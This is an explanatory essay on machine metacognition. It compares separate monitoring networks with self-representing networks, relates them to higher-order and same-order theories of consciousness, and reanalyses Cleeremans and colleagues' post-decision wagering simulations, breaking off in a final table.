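# Separate monitoring networks and self-representing networks in machine metacognition

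## Two ways to build a network that monitors itself

Machine metacognition is the ability of a computer system to track its own processing and report on it. A program that reads digits has a little of this ability if, along with the answer "7", it outputs an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. The estimate is a self-report, meaning an output about the system's own states rather than about the world. Engineers can get self-reports from a neural network by training a second network to read the first one's internal states, or by training a single network so that some of its states carry information about its other states or about themselves. Philosophical theories of consciousness differ in a similar way. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when a distinct state represents it, while same-order theories hold that a conscious state represents itself.

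### Units, states and training

A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Numbers enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the units below it by the connection weights, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1, called its activation. The activations of a whole layer make up its state. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, wrote the total input to unit j as xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is the activation of a lower unit i and wⱼᵢ is the weight between the two. The activation of unit j is then yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)).

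Training sets the weights. For each example the trainer supplies the desired output d, and the error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², summed over all examples and all output units. The training algorithm uses calculus to find the slope of E with respect to every weight, starting at the output layer and working backwards. Gradient descent then changes each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces E, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step. The hidden units develop their roles as the error shrinks, without the trainer specifying what they should represent.

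A first-order network performs a task, such as classifying digits. A separate monitor is a second network that takes the first network's states as input and produces an output about them. In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) trained a small first-order network to classify digits, with 20 input units for the digit's shape, five hidden units and ten output units, one for each digit.

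### Doing the task and judging how it went

Psychologists' methods for scoring metacognition in people can also be used on machines. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish type 1 performance, which is how well a subject does the task, from type 2 performance, which is how well the subject's confidence separates correct answers from errors.

Suppose the classifier sees 100 digits and gets 80 right. A monitor gives high confidence to 72 of the 80 correct answers and to 4 of the 20 errors. Its type 2 hit rate is 72/80, or 0.9, and its type 2 false-alarm rate is 4/20, or 0.2. The gap between these rates shows how well the monitor distinguishes correct answers from errors. A monitor that gave high confidence to all 100 answers would be right 80 times, but both its rates would be 1 and it would have no type 2 ability. In Fleming and Lau's terms, it would have a bias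 towards confidence and no sensitivity. Where confidence comes in degrees, one can vary the threshold between "high" and "low", plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting, and take the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a monitor performing at chance.

Type 2 scores depend on type 1 performance, so a network may look better at monitoring itself merely because it is better at recognising digits. In the extreme case, a subject who is purely guessing is right only by chance, and introspection cannot distinguish correct answers from errors. Fleming and Lau favour a correction called meta-d′, the type 1 sensitivity that an ideal self-monitor would need to produce the observed type 2 scores. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual type 1 sensitivity, d′, gives 1 for an ideal monitor. A value of 0.7 means that 30 percent of the evidence behind the decision did not reach the confidence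 judgement.

### Knowledge in a network and knowledge for the network

Both designs respond to a criticism of ordinary networks. In "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that what such a network learns is available only to the processing that uses it. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, quotes their description of this as knowledge in the system, but "not yet knowledge to the system". Cleeremans and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge *in* the network from knowledge *for* the network.

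They illustrate it with a network that Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", and had to activate the output units for Colin's two aunts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 such facts in the trees, and it learned them all. In two runs from different starting weights, it got all four held-back facts right in one and three in the other.

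Each person had a single input unit, so the input didn't show that Colin was more like his sister than like an Italian stranger. Hinton had placed a group of six units above the input units for people. After training, one of the six mainly separated the English from the Italians, and another tracked generation. No example had mentioned nationality, but it is useful because the English people in the examples have only English relatives, so knowing the nationality cuts the possible answers from 24 to 12.

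The nationality unit only helps to select the right relative. The network cannot sort the 24 people by country or signal that one of its units does. Hinton could report this because he examined the weights from outside, and a separate monitoring network would take over that role. Dennett compares the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest for a clear evolutionary reason that it does not understand.

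Adding an output unit for "Italian" and training it doesn't seem to be enough for the network to monitor itself. The new unit would encode one more fact about people, but nothing about the network's own representations. Cleeremans (2011) similarly points out that every layer of an ordinary network already redescribes the input, so redescription alone can't be what is missing. He calls for a metarepresentation, a representation of another representation as such, and wants it to arise outside the chain of processing that performs the task.

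The slogan makes the divide look sharper than it is. Dennett warns in a note against exaggerating how closely trained knowledge is tied to its original use, since a pianist who has trained only the hands will probably do better on organ pedals than a beginner. In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) nonetheless agrees with Clark and Karmiloff-Smith about standard networks. He also describes a partial remedy from his colleague Andrew Lampinen, in which a pattern of activations specifies the weights of a target network. Another network can then modify the target's knowledge, for instance by changing a strategy for winning a game into one for losing it. McClelland cautions that Lampinen set up the redescription, whereas a child does it unprompted.

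Karmiloff-Smith's work on children suggests that behaviour alone may not reveal what kind of representations a system has. A French-speaking child first uses "un mouchoir" correctly for both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief". Later the child may mistakenly say "un de mouchoir" to mark the number. Then the extra word disappears and the child sounds just as before, but on Karmiloff-Smith's account the underlying representations are now of a different kind.

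### Four questions about the wiring

"Separate" can mean several things when it describes a monitoring network. Cleeremans and colleagues described their monitors for the digit task as "wholly independent" of the first network's causal chain. Four years later, Cleeremans described both networks in one of the same models as part of a single causal chain, and reserved "truly independent" for other models. A monitor can have independent weights and still depend on the first network for the information it needs to report on that network. Four engineering questions distinguish these meanings.

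The two designs differ in whether the monitor shares parameters (the weights and other numbers that training sets) with the network it monitors. In one of the 2007 models, a second network receives a copy of the digit classifier's five hidden activations and is trained to reproduce the state of all 35 units in the classifier. It shares no weights with the classifier. A self-representing version of the classifier could work without a second network. Its output layer would have fifteen units instead of ten, and the five new units would be trained to match the activations of the five hidden units. The new units would have their own incoming weights, but the weights that produce the hidden activations would be used both to classify the digit and to report the hidden state.

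A monitor that reads only outputs has no more information than an outside observer. Hidden states give it more, but not always enough. Cleeremans points out that one can make a classifier answer "9" by showing it a 9, or by setting its hidden units directly to the pattern that a 9 normally causes. The second case is a sort of hallucination. The hidden state and the answer are the same in both cases, so a monitor also needs the input to tell them apart. The fifteen-output network has the same limitation, because its report units receive only the hidden layer's activity. A monitor can also use earlier states. *Engineering Sentience* (2025) proposes a second network that predicts the next first-order state from past ones and lowers its estimate of reliability when the prediction fails.

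The two designs can differ in whether the monitoring error changes the network being monitored. E_task is the error on the digits, and E_self is the error in the self-report. If the designer keeps a separate monitor's error out of the classifier, training adjusts a classifier weight w using only the slope ∂E_task/∂w, and the monitor has to learn to describe the classifier as it is. In the fifteen-output network, training adjusts a shared weight using ∂E_task/∂w + λ ∂E_self/∂w, where λ sets how much the self-report error counts. Training then changes the hidden states as well as the reports about them, so the reports may improve partly because the hidden states have become easier to predict.

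A monitor's output may or may not feed back into behaviour. In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided metacognition into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which supervises it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies their scheme to language models, treats the upward flow of information (monitoring) and the downward flow of decisions (control) as logically independent. A monitor without control only reports confidence, but if a rule blocks the classifier's answer whenever confidence is low, the monitor's output affects behaviour. Cleeremans's models leave out such feedback, though he concedes that a full version of his theory would let the second network influence the first as it works.

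| Question | Digit classifier with a separate monitor | Self-representing digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Own parameters? | Yes, a complete second network | Only the weights into the five report units |
| What does it read? | The hidden state, plus inputs or outputs if the designer connects them | The network's own hidden state |
| Does its error change the classifier? | No | Yes, through the shared weights |
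| Does its output affect behaviour? | Only if the designer adds a route | Only if the designer adds a route, though its training has already altered the hidden state behind the digit |

Features of the two designs can be mixed. An engineer can let a separate monitor's error propagate back into the classifier, so that training the monitor also changes the network it monitors. An engineer can also build a single network but freeze the classifier and train only the five report units, which makes it behave in training like a classifier with a separate monitor. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes another mixed design, a single agent with a self-model that compresses the agent's internal state into a short summary. The part of the agent that selects actions also reads the internal state directly, so it can bypass the summary. Experimenters can therefore run a lesion test,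 disabling the self-model to see what the agent loses. The prediction is that type 2 performance will fall while type 1 performance holds steady.

### Reliable reports, and reports an outsider can check

Two questions matter for choosing between the designs. Which one gives reliable self-reports? And which one lets an outsider verify that they are reliable?

A reliable self-report is accurate and is caused by the state it describes. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a report can be true without being based on that state. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) quotes Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 proposal that people explain their own responses using general theories of cause and effect, not by observing the process itself. A digit monitor could also be accurate without tracking the classifier's hidden units. If the classifier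 usually gets its 1s right and its 8s wrong, the monitor can earn a good type 2 score by assigning high confidence to every "1" and low confidence to every "8". It would then give low confidence to the occasional 8 that the classifier had identified easily.

Causation alone is not enough either, because a badly trained monitor may respond to every change in the hidden layer and still get the confidence wrong. Accuracy also has to be checked against a standard, which depends on the report. "This answer is probably right" is checked against the correct label, and "hidden unit 3 is at 0.8" against the activation itself. Reports about noise are harder to check, because no single state shows how noisy it is. *Engineering Sentience* suggests averaging the noisy states over time and treating the average as the truth.

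A self-report is verifiable if someone outside the system can establish both its accuracy and its cause without relying on the system's own claims. A separate monitor makes the cause easier to test, because the outsider can alter the monitor's copy of the hidden state without disturbing the classifier and see whether the report changes. In the fifteen-output network, a change to the hidden layer may shift both the digit and the report, which makes the cause of the report harder to isolate. But a separate monitor is one more network whose workings someone has to check.

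None of this requires deciding whether the machine is conscious. Cleeremans imagines a thermostat that constantly announces the temperature and its own decisions about the furnace. He denies that it is conscious, because the announcing is just an extra process added to the switch and the device does not care whether the room is hot or cold. Its announcements could still be perfectly reliable, and an electrician could check them by tracing the wires.

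## The dispute between higher-order and same-order theories

Philosophers on both sides hold that a conscious state is one its owner is aware of, and that this awareness is a representation of the state. They disagree about how that representation is related to the state.

### From awareness to representation

The philosopher David Armstrong gives the example of a driver who daydreams for several miles. The driver must have been seeing the road, or the car would have crashed, but afterwards doesn't seem to have been conscious of it. The example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, suggests that seeing can be unconscious and that conscious seeing needs something more.

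In *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Uriah Kriegel (2007) sets out the reasoning that both camps accept. A mental state is unconscious if its owner is completely unaware of it, so the owner of a conscious state is aware of that state. Being aware of something involves representing it, so the owner of a conscious state represents that state.

Both premises have critics. Fred Dretske imagined someone who looks at thirteen spots and then at twelve of the same spots, sees them all clearly, and doesn't notice any difference. He concluded that the experience of the extra spot was conscious although the viewer was not aware of having it. Weisberg (2020), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, replies that the viewer can be aware of the experience without being aware of it as the difference between the two displays. William Lycan, who had published a version of the argument,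 later gave up the other premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, he came to think that attention makes people aware of their mental states without representing them.

Even if the argument works, representing a mental state is not enough to make it conscious. A patient who learns of a repressed anger from a therapist comes to represent it, but the anger may stay unconscious. Both kinds of theory therefore require an "appropriate" representation.

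### A separate thought or a part of the state

David Rosenthal, the best-known higher-order theorist, holds that the appropriate representation is a thought. When someone consciously sees a red ball, they have a visual state that represents the ball and, at about the same time, a thought with the content "I, myself, am seeing a red ball". The thought must be an assertion, because wondering whether one sees red would not make one aware of anything. It also must not come from any inference or observation that the person is aware of, which excludes what the patient learned from the therapist.

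In Rosenthal's theory, the higher-order thought is normally unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end. He allows a third level only for introspection, when someone attends to their own experience.

On the higher-order view, the visual state and the thought can each occur without the other. Same-order theorists deny this, and Kriegel defines the two camps by that disagreement. Both say that a state M is conscious if and only if its owner is in a state M* that appropriately represents M. Same-order theorists add that M and M* stand in a constitutive relation, meaning one that holds of necessity, such as identity or the relation of part to whole. Higher-order theorists say that no such relation holds between them.

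Rocco Gennaro's "wide intrinsicality view" keeps the higher-order thought but counts it as part of the conscious state. In Robert Van Gulick's theory of "higher-order global states", a perception becomes conscious when the brain integrates it into a large, unified state whose organisation provides the self-awareness.

### Kriegel's versions

Kriegel formulates eleven versions of the same-order theory. Three of them join other versions with "or", and he objects that these three leave out whatever all conscious states have in common.

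In the identity version, M and M* are the same state, so a conscious state represents itself. This is hard to explain because a state can't cause itself, and naturalistic accounts of representation, very roughly, require a causal link between a representation and what it represents, as when a tree causes someone's perception of it. The philosopher Joseph Levine, reviewing Kriegel's later book, adds that on a causal account either everything represents itself or nothing does.

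In the part-whole version, M* is a logical part of M. Being glad that the weather is nice includes believing that it is nice, and an experience of blue would include awareness of that experience in the same way. But gladness does not cause the belief it contains, so the causal difficulty remains. Kriegel also considers the reverse, in which the experience is part of the awareness of it. He finds this implausible for ordinary seeing, where attention is on the object rather than the experience.

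The compound version gives the conscious state two parts, one of which represents the other, so a causal link between them is possible. Kriegel illustrates how one logical part of a thing can cause another with the example of a hard-boiled egg, which is hard because it is boiled. But this version may differ from Rosenthal's only in wording. Both need a monitored state and a monitoring state, and the compound theorist applies the word "conscious" to the pair.

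Kriegel tries to show that the two kinds of theory really differ by distinguishing sums from complexes. A sum exists as long as its parts do, but a complex also needs its parts to be connected. A molecule, for example, stops existing when its atoms separate, even though the atoms survive. Kriegel reads Gennaro as treating the conscious state as a mere sum, a reading that Gennaro rejects. Kriegel takes the state to be a complex, and he reads Van Gulick as doing the same. On this view, a psychological process connects the parts, comparable to the way the brain joins the colour and the sound of a passing car. If that process fails, the person still has both parts, and Rosenthal would call the monitored state conscious, but Kriegel would not.

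Kriegel illustrates the difference between a sum and a complex with an imaginary blindsight patient from Charles Siewert. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, can guess correctly about things they deny seeing. Siewert's patient can also prompt herself to make judgements about what is there, and further judgements about those judgements. She could have an unconscious perception and a second-order judgement about it. Kriegel says she has the sum of these states but not the complex. He thinks experiments could detect the difference, because an integrated whole should have effects that its parts lack when they merely occur together.

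He also suggests that M* might represent the whole conscious state by representing the other part, as a painting can represent a cabinet by showing its front door. He admits that it is unclear when representing a part amounts to representing the whole. What someone represents only indirectly may also not show up in their experience.

Levine doubts that integration turns two representations into one. When the brain binds "x is red" to "y is square", the result is a new representation, "z is red and square". If one part of Kriegel's complex still represents a tomato and the other still represents the first part, they remain two representations, however closely the brain connects them. If their contents merge, no separate part is left to represent the other. Levine therefore distinguishes single states with one vehicle, the physical item that carries a content, from single states with two.

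### Is awareness of one's own states immediate?

Kriegel has two arguments against the higher-order theory. In the first, someone sleeps badly, can't concentrate, and infers that they are anxious about an upcoming banquet with their in-laws. They may be right, but the inference doesn't make the anxiety conscious, so the awareness that makes a state conscious has to be immediate.

On the higher-order view, a perception of a tree normally helps cause the thought about that perception, so a process that takes time separates the two. On the compound view, that process runs between the two parts and ends before the conscious state exists. The conscious state contains the awareness from the start, so no process separates them.

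Rosenthal replies that the awareness only has to seem unmediated. People are unaware of the process that leads from the perception to the thought, so nothing seems to them to come between the two. Only a conscious inference would make the awareness seem mediated.

Kriegel answers that a conscious inference can start only from conscious premises. The perception is unconscious until the higher-order thought arises, so no process leading from the perception to that thought could be a conscious inference, and Rosenthal's condition excludes nothing. If Rosenthal instead required that the thought not arise from the perception at all, a state that made its owner aware of it would have to stay unconscious, when it should be conscious. If he required that the thought arise from the perception, he would allow conscious inferences from it, and those do seem mediated.

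The reply seems to rest on too narrow a reading of Rosenthal's condition. As Weisberg states it, the condition excludes any inference or observation the person is aware of, wherever it starts. The condition therefore excludes both the patient, who infers the anger from what the therapist said, and the bad sleeper, who infers the anxiety from the lost sleep. Bernard Kobes's case, which Kriegel mentions in a note, is a harder problem for Rosenthal. Training or surgery might make someone aware of the inference behind a higher-order thought, and it is hard to believe that their perception would then stop being conscious.

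### Consciousness as a relation

The second argument starts from the higher-order view that consciousness is a relation between a state and something outside it. Philosophers widely accept that a mental state's causal powers depend entirely on its intrinsic properties. If both claims are true, being conscious adds nothing to what a state can cause.

In Rosenthal's theory, a perception's being conscious consists in there being a higher-order thought about it. The thought doesn't produce consciousness in the perception. Kriegel points out that if the thought instead altered the perception and so gave it new effects, that would be a different theory. Rosenthal partly accepts that consciousness adds no effects, writing that a state's role in planning and reasoning is the same whether or not it is conscious. Kriegel objects that playing down the effects of consciousness is not enough, because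 the argument threatens to leave it with none at all.

Higher-order theorists must also explain why thinking about a mental state makes it conscious when thinking about the internal state of a stone does not. Requiring the thought and the state it represents to belong to the same organism doesn't help, because people represent states of their skin without those states becoming conscious. Theorists can stipulate that only mental states qualify, but Kriegel finds this arbitrary, since on their theory representing a state doesn't change it.

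Weisberg's better answer is that the higher-order thought has the form "I, myself, am in such-and-such a state", and nobody can think this of a stone's state. Someone with jaundice might correctly think "I am metabolising bilirubin slowly", but the liver has no connections that would trigger such a thought spontaneously.

Kriegel claims that the same-order theory avoids both difficulties because a state that represents itself, or contains its own representation, needs nothing beyond itself to be conscious. Similarly, having an arm is a relation, but not to anything outside oneself.

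The puzzle about the stone applies to same-order theories too, because representing oneself is no more remarkable than representing something else. In *Representationalisms*, Kenneth Williford borrows Ruth Millikan's example of the splash of a beaver's tail, which can represent, among other things, the time at which it occurs. The splash is partly about itself, but it isn't conscious. Williford had defended the identity version, but in *From self-representation to self-acquaintance* he says he gave up on reducing consciousness to self-representation.

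### Red described as green, and thoughts about nothing

Higher-order thoughts, like other representations, can be wrong. Weisberg compares three people who each have the higher-order thought "I, myself, am seeing red". One is seeing red, another is seeing green, and the third is in no visual state. If the thought determines how things seem, all three have the same experience of red.

This makes the first-order state look unnecessary. The theory was meant to explain consciousness as a relation between two unconscious states, but in the third person's case the higher-order thought is enough by itself. This may also lead to a contradiction, because a conscious state is supposed to be the state one is aware of, and the state the third person is aware of doesn't exist.

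Rosenthal accepts that a higher-order thought is enough for a conscious experience, even without a first-order state. He points to dental patients who feel pain during drilling although the nerves in the tooth are dead. Fear, noise and vibration apparently lead them to think they are in pain, and once they learn that the nerves are dead, they feel only the vibration. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the expectation of pain may have caused a real first-order pain.

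In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Lau and Brown argue from experimental and clinical evidence that conscious experience sometimes occurs without a first-order representation. Their evidence includes Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost much of their sight have vivid visual hallucinations. Weisberg calls such claims controversial because opponents can interpret the data in other ways.

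Weisberg replies that the brain has many connections running back from higher areas to lower ones, so a thought without a target might get no feedback and die out. A thought that badly misrepresents its target might die out too, leaving only small errors such as taking green for turquoise. He concedes that this doesn't settle the question in principle, since one can still ask what such a thought would be like if it occurred. He also argues that the thought always has a target, because it is about the person who has it. The third person's thought is therefore a false thought about a real subject. Finally, he considers a more radical position, on which the state one is aware of need not exist, just as Macbeth is in some sense aware of a dagger that isn't there.

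Gennaro denies that the third person has any experience. A higher-order thought is normally unconscious, so he sees little sense in supposing that it could be an experience by itself. He thinks both the thought and its target must be present. He also holds that the thought can't misdescribe its target in ordinary outward-looking experience, though in introspection someone may mistake jealousy for anger.

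### Same-order theories and the same errors

The identity version rules out the third person's case, because a state can't represent itself without existing, but the state may still misrepresent its own properties. Weisberg (2008), in *Same old, same old*, argued that same-order theorists therefore don't escape the objection.

Kidd (2009), in *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, develops this argument for the three main versions. In Kriegel's complex, the representing part must occur with a second part, but it can represent red while the second part represents green. The experience is then of red, and the second part has no effect on it, just as in Rosenthal's theory.

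Van Gulick could say that integration alone makes a state conscious. Against this, Weisberg had described a jealousy that affects a person's mood, speech and heartbeat, and so has connections throughout the mind, but is still unconscious. Gennaro's infallible thoughts would solve the problem, but Kidd complains that Gennaro doesn't explain why they are infallible. Kidd suggests that they work like the word "this", picking out whatever state accompanies them in the complex. On this account, error would be logically possible but would never occur in the actual world.

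In his later book, Kriegel accepted that the two parts can disagree. According to Levine, Kriegel held that if the first-order part represents a tomato as red and the higher-order part represents that state as an experience of green, the person experiences green. Levine replies that this brings back the problem of the thought with no target. If the higher-order part occurred alone, there would be no integrated state, but Levine argues that Kriegel has given no reason why this should seem any different to the person.

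Vincent Picciuto proposes a version that rules out the mismatch. Its higher-order part quotes the perception instead of describing it, much as a sentence can quote a word by containing it.

### Which networks fit which theory

Engineers can build most of these arrangements.

| Version | Network that fits it | Can the report occur without its target? | Can the report be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order | A first-order network and a separate monitor | Yes | Yes |
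| Compound, as a sum | One network that also predicts its own hidden layer | Yes | Yes |
| Compound, as a complex | The same network, with the prediction fed back into the hidden layer | Yes, if someone cuts the connection | Yes |
| Quotation | A report that contains the hidden activations themselves | No | Not about those activations |
| Identity | No clear trained example | No | About its properties, according to Kriegel |

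Separate classifier and monitoring networks fit the higher-order view because each can run without the other. An engineer can disconnect the digit classifier and feed its monitor a made-up pattern of hidden-unit activity, and the monitor's output will describe a state that no classifier is in. The second-order networks that Cleeremans and his colleagues based on Rosenthal's theory have this structure.

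The fifteen-output classifier described earlier fits the compound version. Its five report units represent its five hidden units, and the hidden units cause the report. Kriegel's idea about causal powers provides a test of whether the hidden layer and the report form a sum or a complex. Deleting the report units after training would not change any digit output, because the ten digit units depend only on the hidden layer. The hidden layer and the report together do nothing that they wouldn't do separately, so they are a sum.

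Self-prediction training shapes the hidden layer, but that influence ends when the training ends. Feeding the report back into the hidden layer would bring the network closer to a complex, since the report would then help determine the digit. A separate monitor with feedback would have the same effect, so an engineer can't use the number of networks to tell which of the two they have built.

Sharing a network doesn't prevent reports without a target either. If an engineer sets all five hidden units to 0, each report unit receives a total input of 0 and outputs 1/(1 + e⁰), which is 0.5. The network then reports five half-active units when all five are inactive. This is a small example of Levine's objection, because the hidden layer and the report are two vehicles, and one can go wrong without the other.

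### Can one state do both jobs?

Strict identity requires a single vehicle, so the same activations must represent both the digit and themselves. Training each unit to match its own current activation teaches the network nothing, because the error is zero whatever the weights are. Even an untrained network meets this criterion, much as Levine warned that everything might represent itself. Training each unit to predict its activation a moment later gives the network something to learn, but the representing state and the represented state are then different, which strict identity rules out.

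Peter Carruthers once argued that what a state represents depends partly on how other systems are prepared to use it. On this view, a perception of green that is available to a system for thinking about experiences would represent both green and the experience of green. A hidden layer that feeds both a digit output and a confidence output might then count as one state with two contents. Whether it does depends on one's theory of representation, which no measurement of the network would settle. Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories.

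A more promising candidate is activity that encodes a stimulus together with its own reliability. Peters and Azimi Asrari discuss probabilistic population codes, a theory of how groups of neurons might do this. Suppose each neuron in a group responds most to lines of a particular tilt. The neurons that fire most indicate the tilt, and the overall strength of firing, called the gain, indicates how certain that tilt is.

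In a simple textbook case, each neuron's response falls off around its preferred tilt in a bell curve of width σ, and the neurons fire independently at random. After N spikes in total, the variance of the estimated tilt is σ²/N. If σ is 20 degrees, 25 spikes give a standard deviation of 4 degrees and 100 spikes give 2 degrees. The same spikes carry the tilt and the margin of error, so a single vehicle represents both.

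Peters and Azimi Asrari nevertheless count this as uncertainty in a first-order representation, which they distinguish from a higher-order representation of that uncertainty. Other researchers have decoded such uncertainty from scans of the human visual cortex, found that people's judgements vary more when it is high, and concluded that people monitor their own uncertainty. Peters and Azimi Asrari reply that the results show only that uncertainty affects decisions. It could do so without the brain estimating it, just as a trembling hand spoils someone's writing without representing the tremor.

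The activity can misrepresent its own reliability, which strengthens the case for self-representation. Suppose a fault duplicates every spike, so that 25 spikes become 50 without adding any evidence. The margin of error implied by the gain falls from 4 degrees to about 2.8, although the estimate is no better.

But this error can be described without mentioning the neurons. The activity represents the line as tilted at, say, 40 degrees give or take 2.8, and that is an overconfident representation of the line. It is not a metarepresentation, because it doesn't represent the activity as a representation. To get a report about the activity, an engineer would have to add a component that reads the gain and estimates how reliable the activity is, and that component would be a second vehicle. So the candidate fails, and strict identity still has no convincing example among trained networks.

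### The parts of the dispute that matter for engineering

Independence matters because, in a lesion test, an engineer must be able to remove the report without removing the state it describes. This would be impossible with a strictly self-representing state, so the unity that attracts same-order theorists would make a machine's self-reports harder to verify.

Error matters for both separate monitors and self-predicting networks because neither design guarantees accuracy. Philosophers on both sides treat a mismatch between a state and its representation as a problem for a theory, while an engineer can treat it as an ordinary fault and measure how often it occurs. Quotation avoids this fault by copying the activations themselves, but the user must then work out from them whether the answer is likely to be right.

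A self-report is reliable only if the state it describes causes it. Kriegel's worry about immediacy becomes a practical problem of delay, because a monitor that takes several steps to produce a report may describe a state that the first-order network has already left.

Engineers can leave the remaining questions to philosophers. A network does the same thing whether "conscious" applies to the monitored state or to the pair. Engineers can also detect a mismatch without knowing what it would be like from the inside. If the hidden layer holds the pattern for a 4 and the monitor outputs the pattern for a 9, an engineer can read both and record the error.

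## A second network that bets on the first network's answers

Between 2007 and 2012, Axel Cleeremans, Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali at the Université Libre de Bruxelles built a series of small first-order networks with separate monitors. They started with two monitors for digit classifiers, one that reconstructed the classifier's state and one that bet on its answers.

### Reconstructing the classifier's state

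In the first simulation, described earlier, the monitor receives the activations of the digit classifier's five hidden units and has to reproduce the activations of all 35 of the classifier's units. The monitor has its own hidden layer of five or ten units.

The two networks trained at the same time for 1,000 epochs, each a single pass through the ten digits. Cleeremans and colleagues expressed each network's error as a proportion of its error before training. The classifier improved faster at first, but the monitor overtook it after 50 to 100 epochs, when the classifier still had about 40 percent of its original error. If the monitor had only five hidden units of its own, the classifier eventually moved ahead again.

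They concluded that once the hidden patterns become stable, a monitor can extract information from them that the classifier cannot yet use. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the two proportions measure different tasks. Five of the monitor's 35 targets were copies of its inputs, and with only ten digits, the monitor could succeed by learning to match ten hidden patterns to ten states. The monitor's slow start is a more useful result, because it suggests that the monitor can't learn to describe a hidden layer that is still changing.

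### Why the betting got worse before it got better

The second simulation was based on post-decision wagering, a method from psychology in which a person makes a decision and then places a high or low bet on it. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey had just proposed the method as a measure of awareness. Some people decide better than chance but don't bet more on their right answers than on their wrong ones. Persaud and his colleagues took this as a sign that they are unaware of the knowledge they are using.

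The new classifier had seven input units, one for each segment of a digital-watch display, 100 hidden units and ten output units. Its hidden units fed 100 hidden units in the monitor, which fed two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. The monitor was trained to bet high when the classifier named the digit correctly and low when it didn't. The monitor's learning rate was 0.1 in a "high awareness" condition and a million times smaller in a "low awareness" condition.

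In both conditions, the betting got worse over the first 40 epochs while the classifier improved. At about epoch 40, the classifier was right half the time and the bets were at chance. Then the betting improved. Cleeremans and colleagues found that the monitors mostly bet low in the early epochs, when most answers were wrong, and mostly bet high later. They call the period around epoch 40, when neither strategy worked, the monitor's "most doubtful moment".

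A monitor could produce at least part of this curve without reading the hidden layer. A bet is advantageous if it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. If the classifier gets a proportion p of the digits right, a monitor that always bets low makes advantageous bets on 1 − p of the trials, and one that always bets high makes them on p. An untrained classifier is right about one time in ten, so always betting low scores about 90 percent. That score falls to 70 percent when p reaches 0.3 and to 50 percent when p reaches 0.5. If the monitor then switches to always betting high, its score rises with p, reaching 80 percent when p is 0.8.

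So the score can fall to chance and recover even though the monitor never has any type 2 ability. It has learned only the base rate, which is how often the classifier is right overall.

Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that near epoch 40 the monitor abandons its safe strategy and starts learning to separate right answers from wrong ones using the hidden patterns. That may have happened, but the share of advantageous bets can't confirm it. Confirming it would require measuring the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, or testing the monitor on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A monitor that has learned only the base rate can still show a user that the classifier is unreliable in general, but not which answers to distrust.

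### The comparator

*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) introduced a monitor that compares the first-order network's input with its output instead of reading its hidden units. The first-order network is an autoassociator, which learns to reproduce its input on its output units. For each pair of input and output units, the monitor has a comparator unit that subtracts the output from the input. If an input unit is at 0.9 and the matching output unit is at 0.2, the comparator unit is at 0.7. When the network reproduces its input well, all the comparator units are near zero.

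The connections into the comparator are fixed, so the monitor learns only the weights from the comparator units to the two betting units. The more active betting unit determines the bet.

Comparator units have a fixed meaning, which gives this design an advantage over a monitor that reads hidden units. A comparator unit at 0.7 always means that the first network has reproduced too little of the corresponding part of the input, whereas the meaning of a hidden unit at 0.7 depends on the weights around it.

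But the design works only when the input contains the right answer. A digit classifier receives an image of a digit and outputs a label, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

The signs of the differences also cause a problem, because the bet depends on a weighted sum of the differences. Suppose an autoassociator misses a flash of light, with an input of 0.9 and an output of 0.1, so the difference is +0.8. If it instead reports a flash that wasn't there, the difference is about −0.8. A monitor that bets low when the difference is large and positive will catch the miss, but it will favor a high bet even more strongly for the false report than for a perfect reproduction. Squaring the differences before summing them would avoid this.

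### Simulated blindsight

Persaud and his colleagues tested GY, a patient with blindsight. When they showed him faint stimuli in his blind field, he located 74 percent of them correctly but bet low on most of his correct answers. With clearer stimuli, he located 90 percent correctly and his bets matched his accuracy well.

To simulate this, Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to locate a stimulus and to bet on their answers at the same time, then tested them on the familiar patterns and on versions with more background noise. They added noise rather than cutting the connections between the two networks because a cut would obviously have separated performance from betting.

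The networks were right on 80 percent of the clear patterns and 78.5 percent of the degraded ones. Their bets were advantageous on 66 percent of the clear trials but only 48.5 percent of the degraded ones. Pasquali and colleagues call the 48.5 percent figure chance level and say the simulation closely matches the results from GY.

The table below is an original calculation from the published percentages. It separates how well the monitor distinguishes right answers from wrong ones from its overall tendency to bet high. The type 2 d′ is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after both are converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. For the clear patterns, this is 0.34 − (−0.76), or about 1.1. The bias, c, is minus half the sum of the two converted rates. It is 0 for a neutral monitor and positive for a cautious one.

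| | Clear patterns | Degraded patterns |
|---|---|---|
| High bets on correct answers | 50.5 of 80 (63%) | 29 of 78.5 (37%) |
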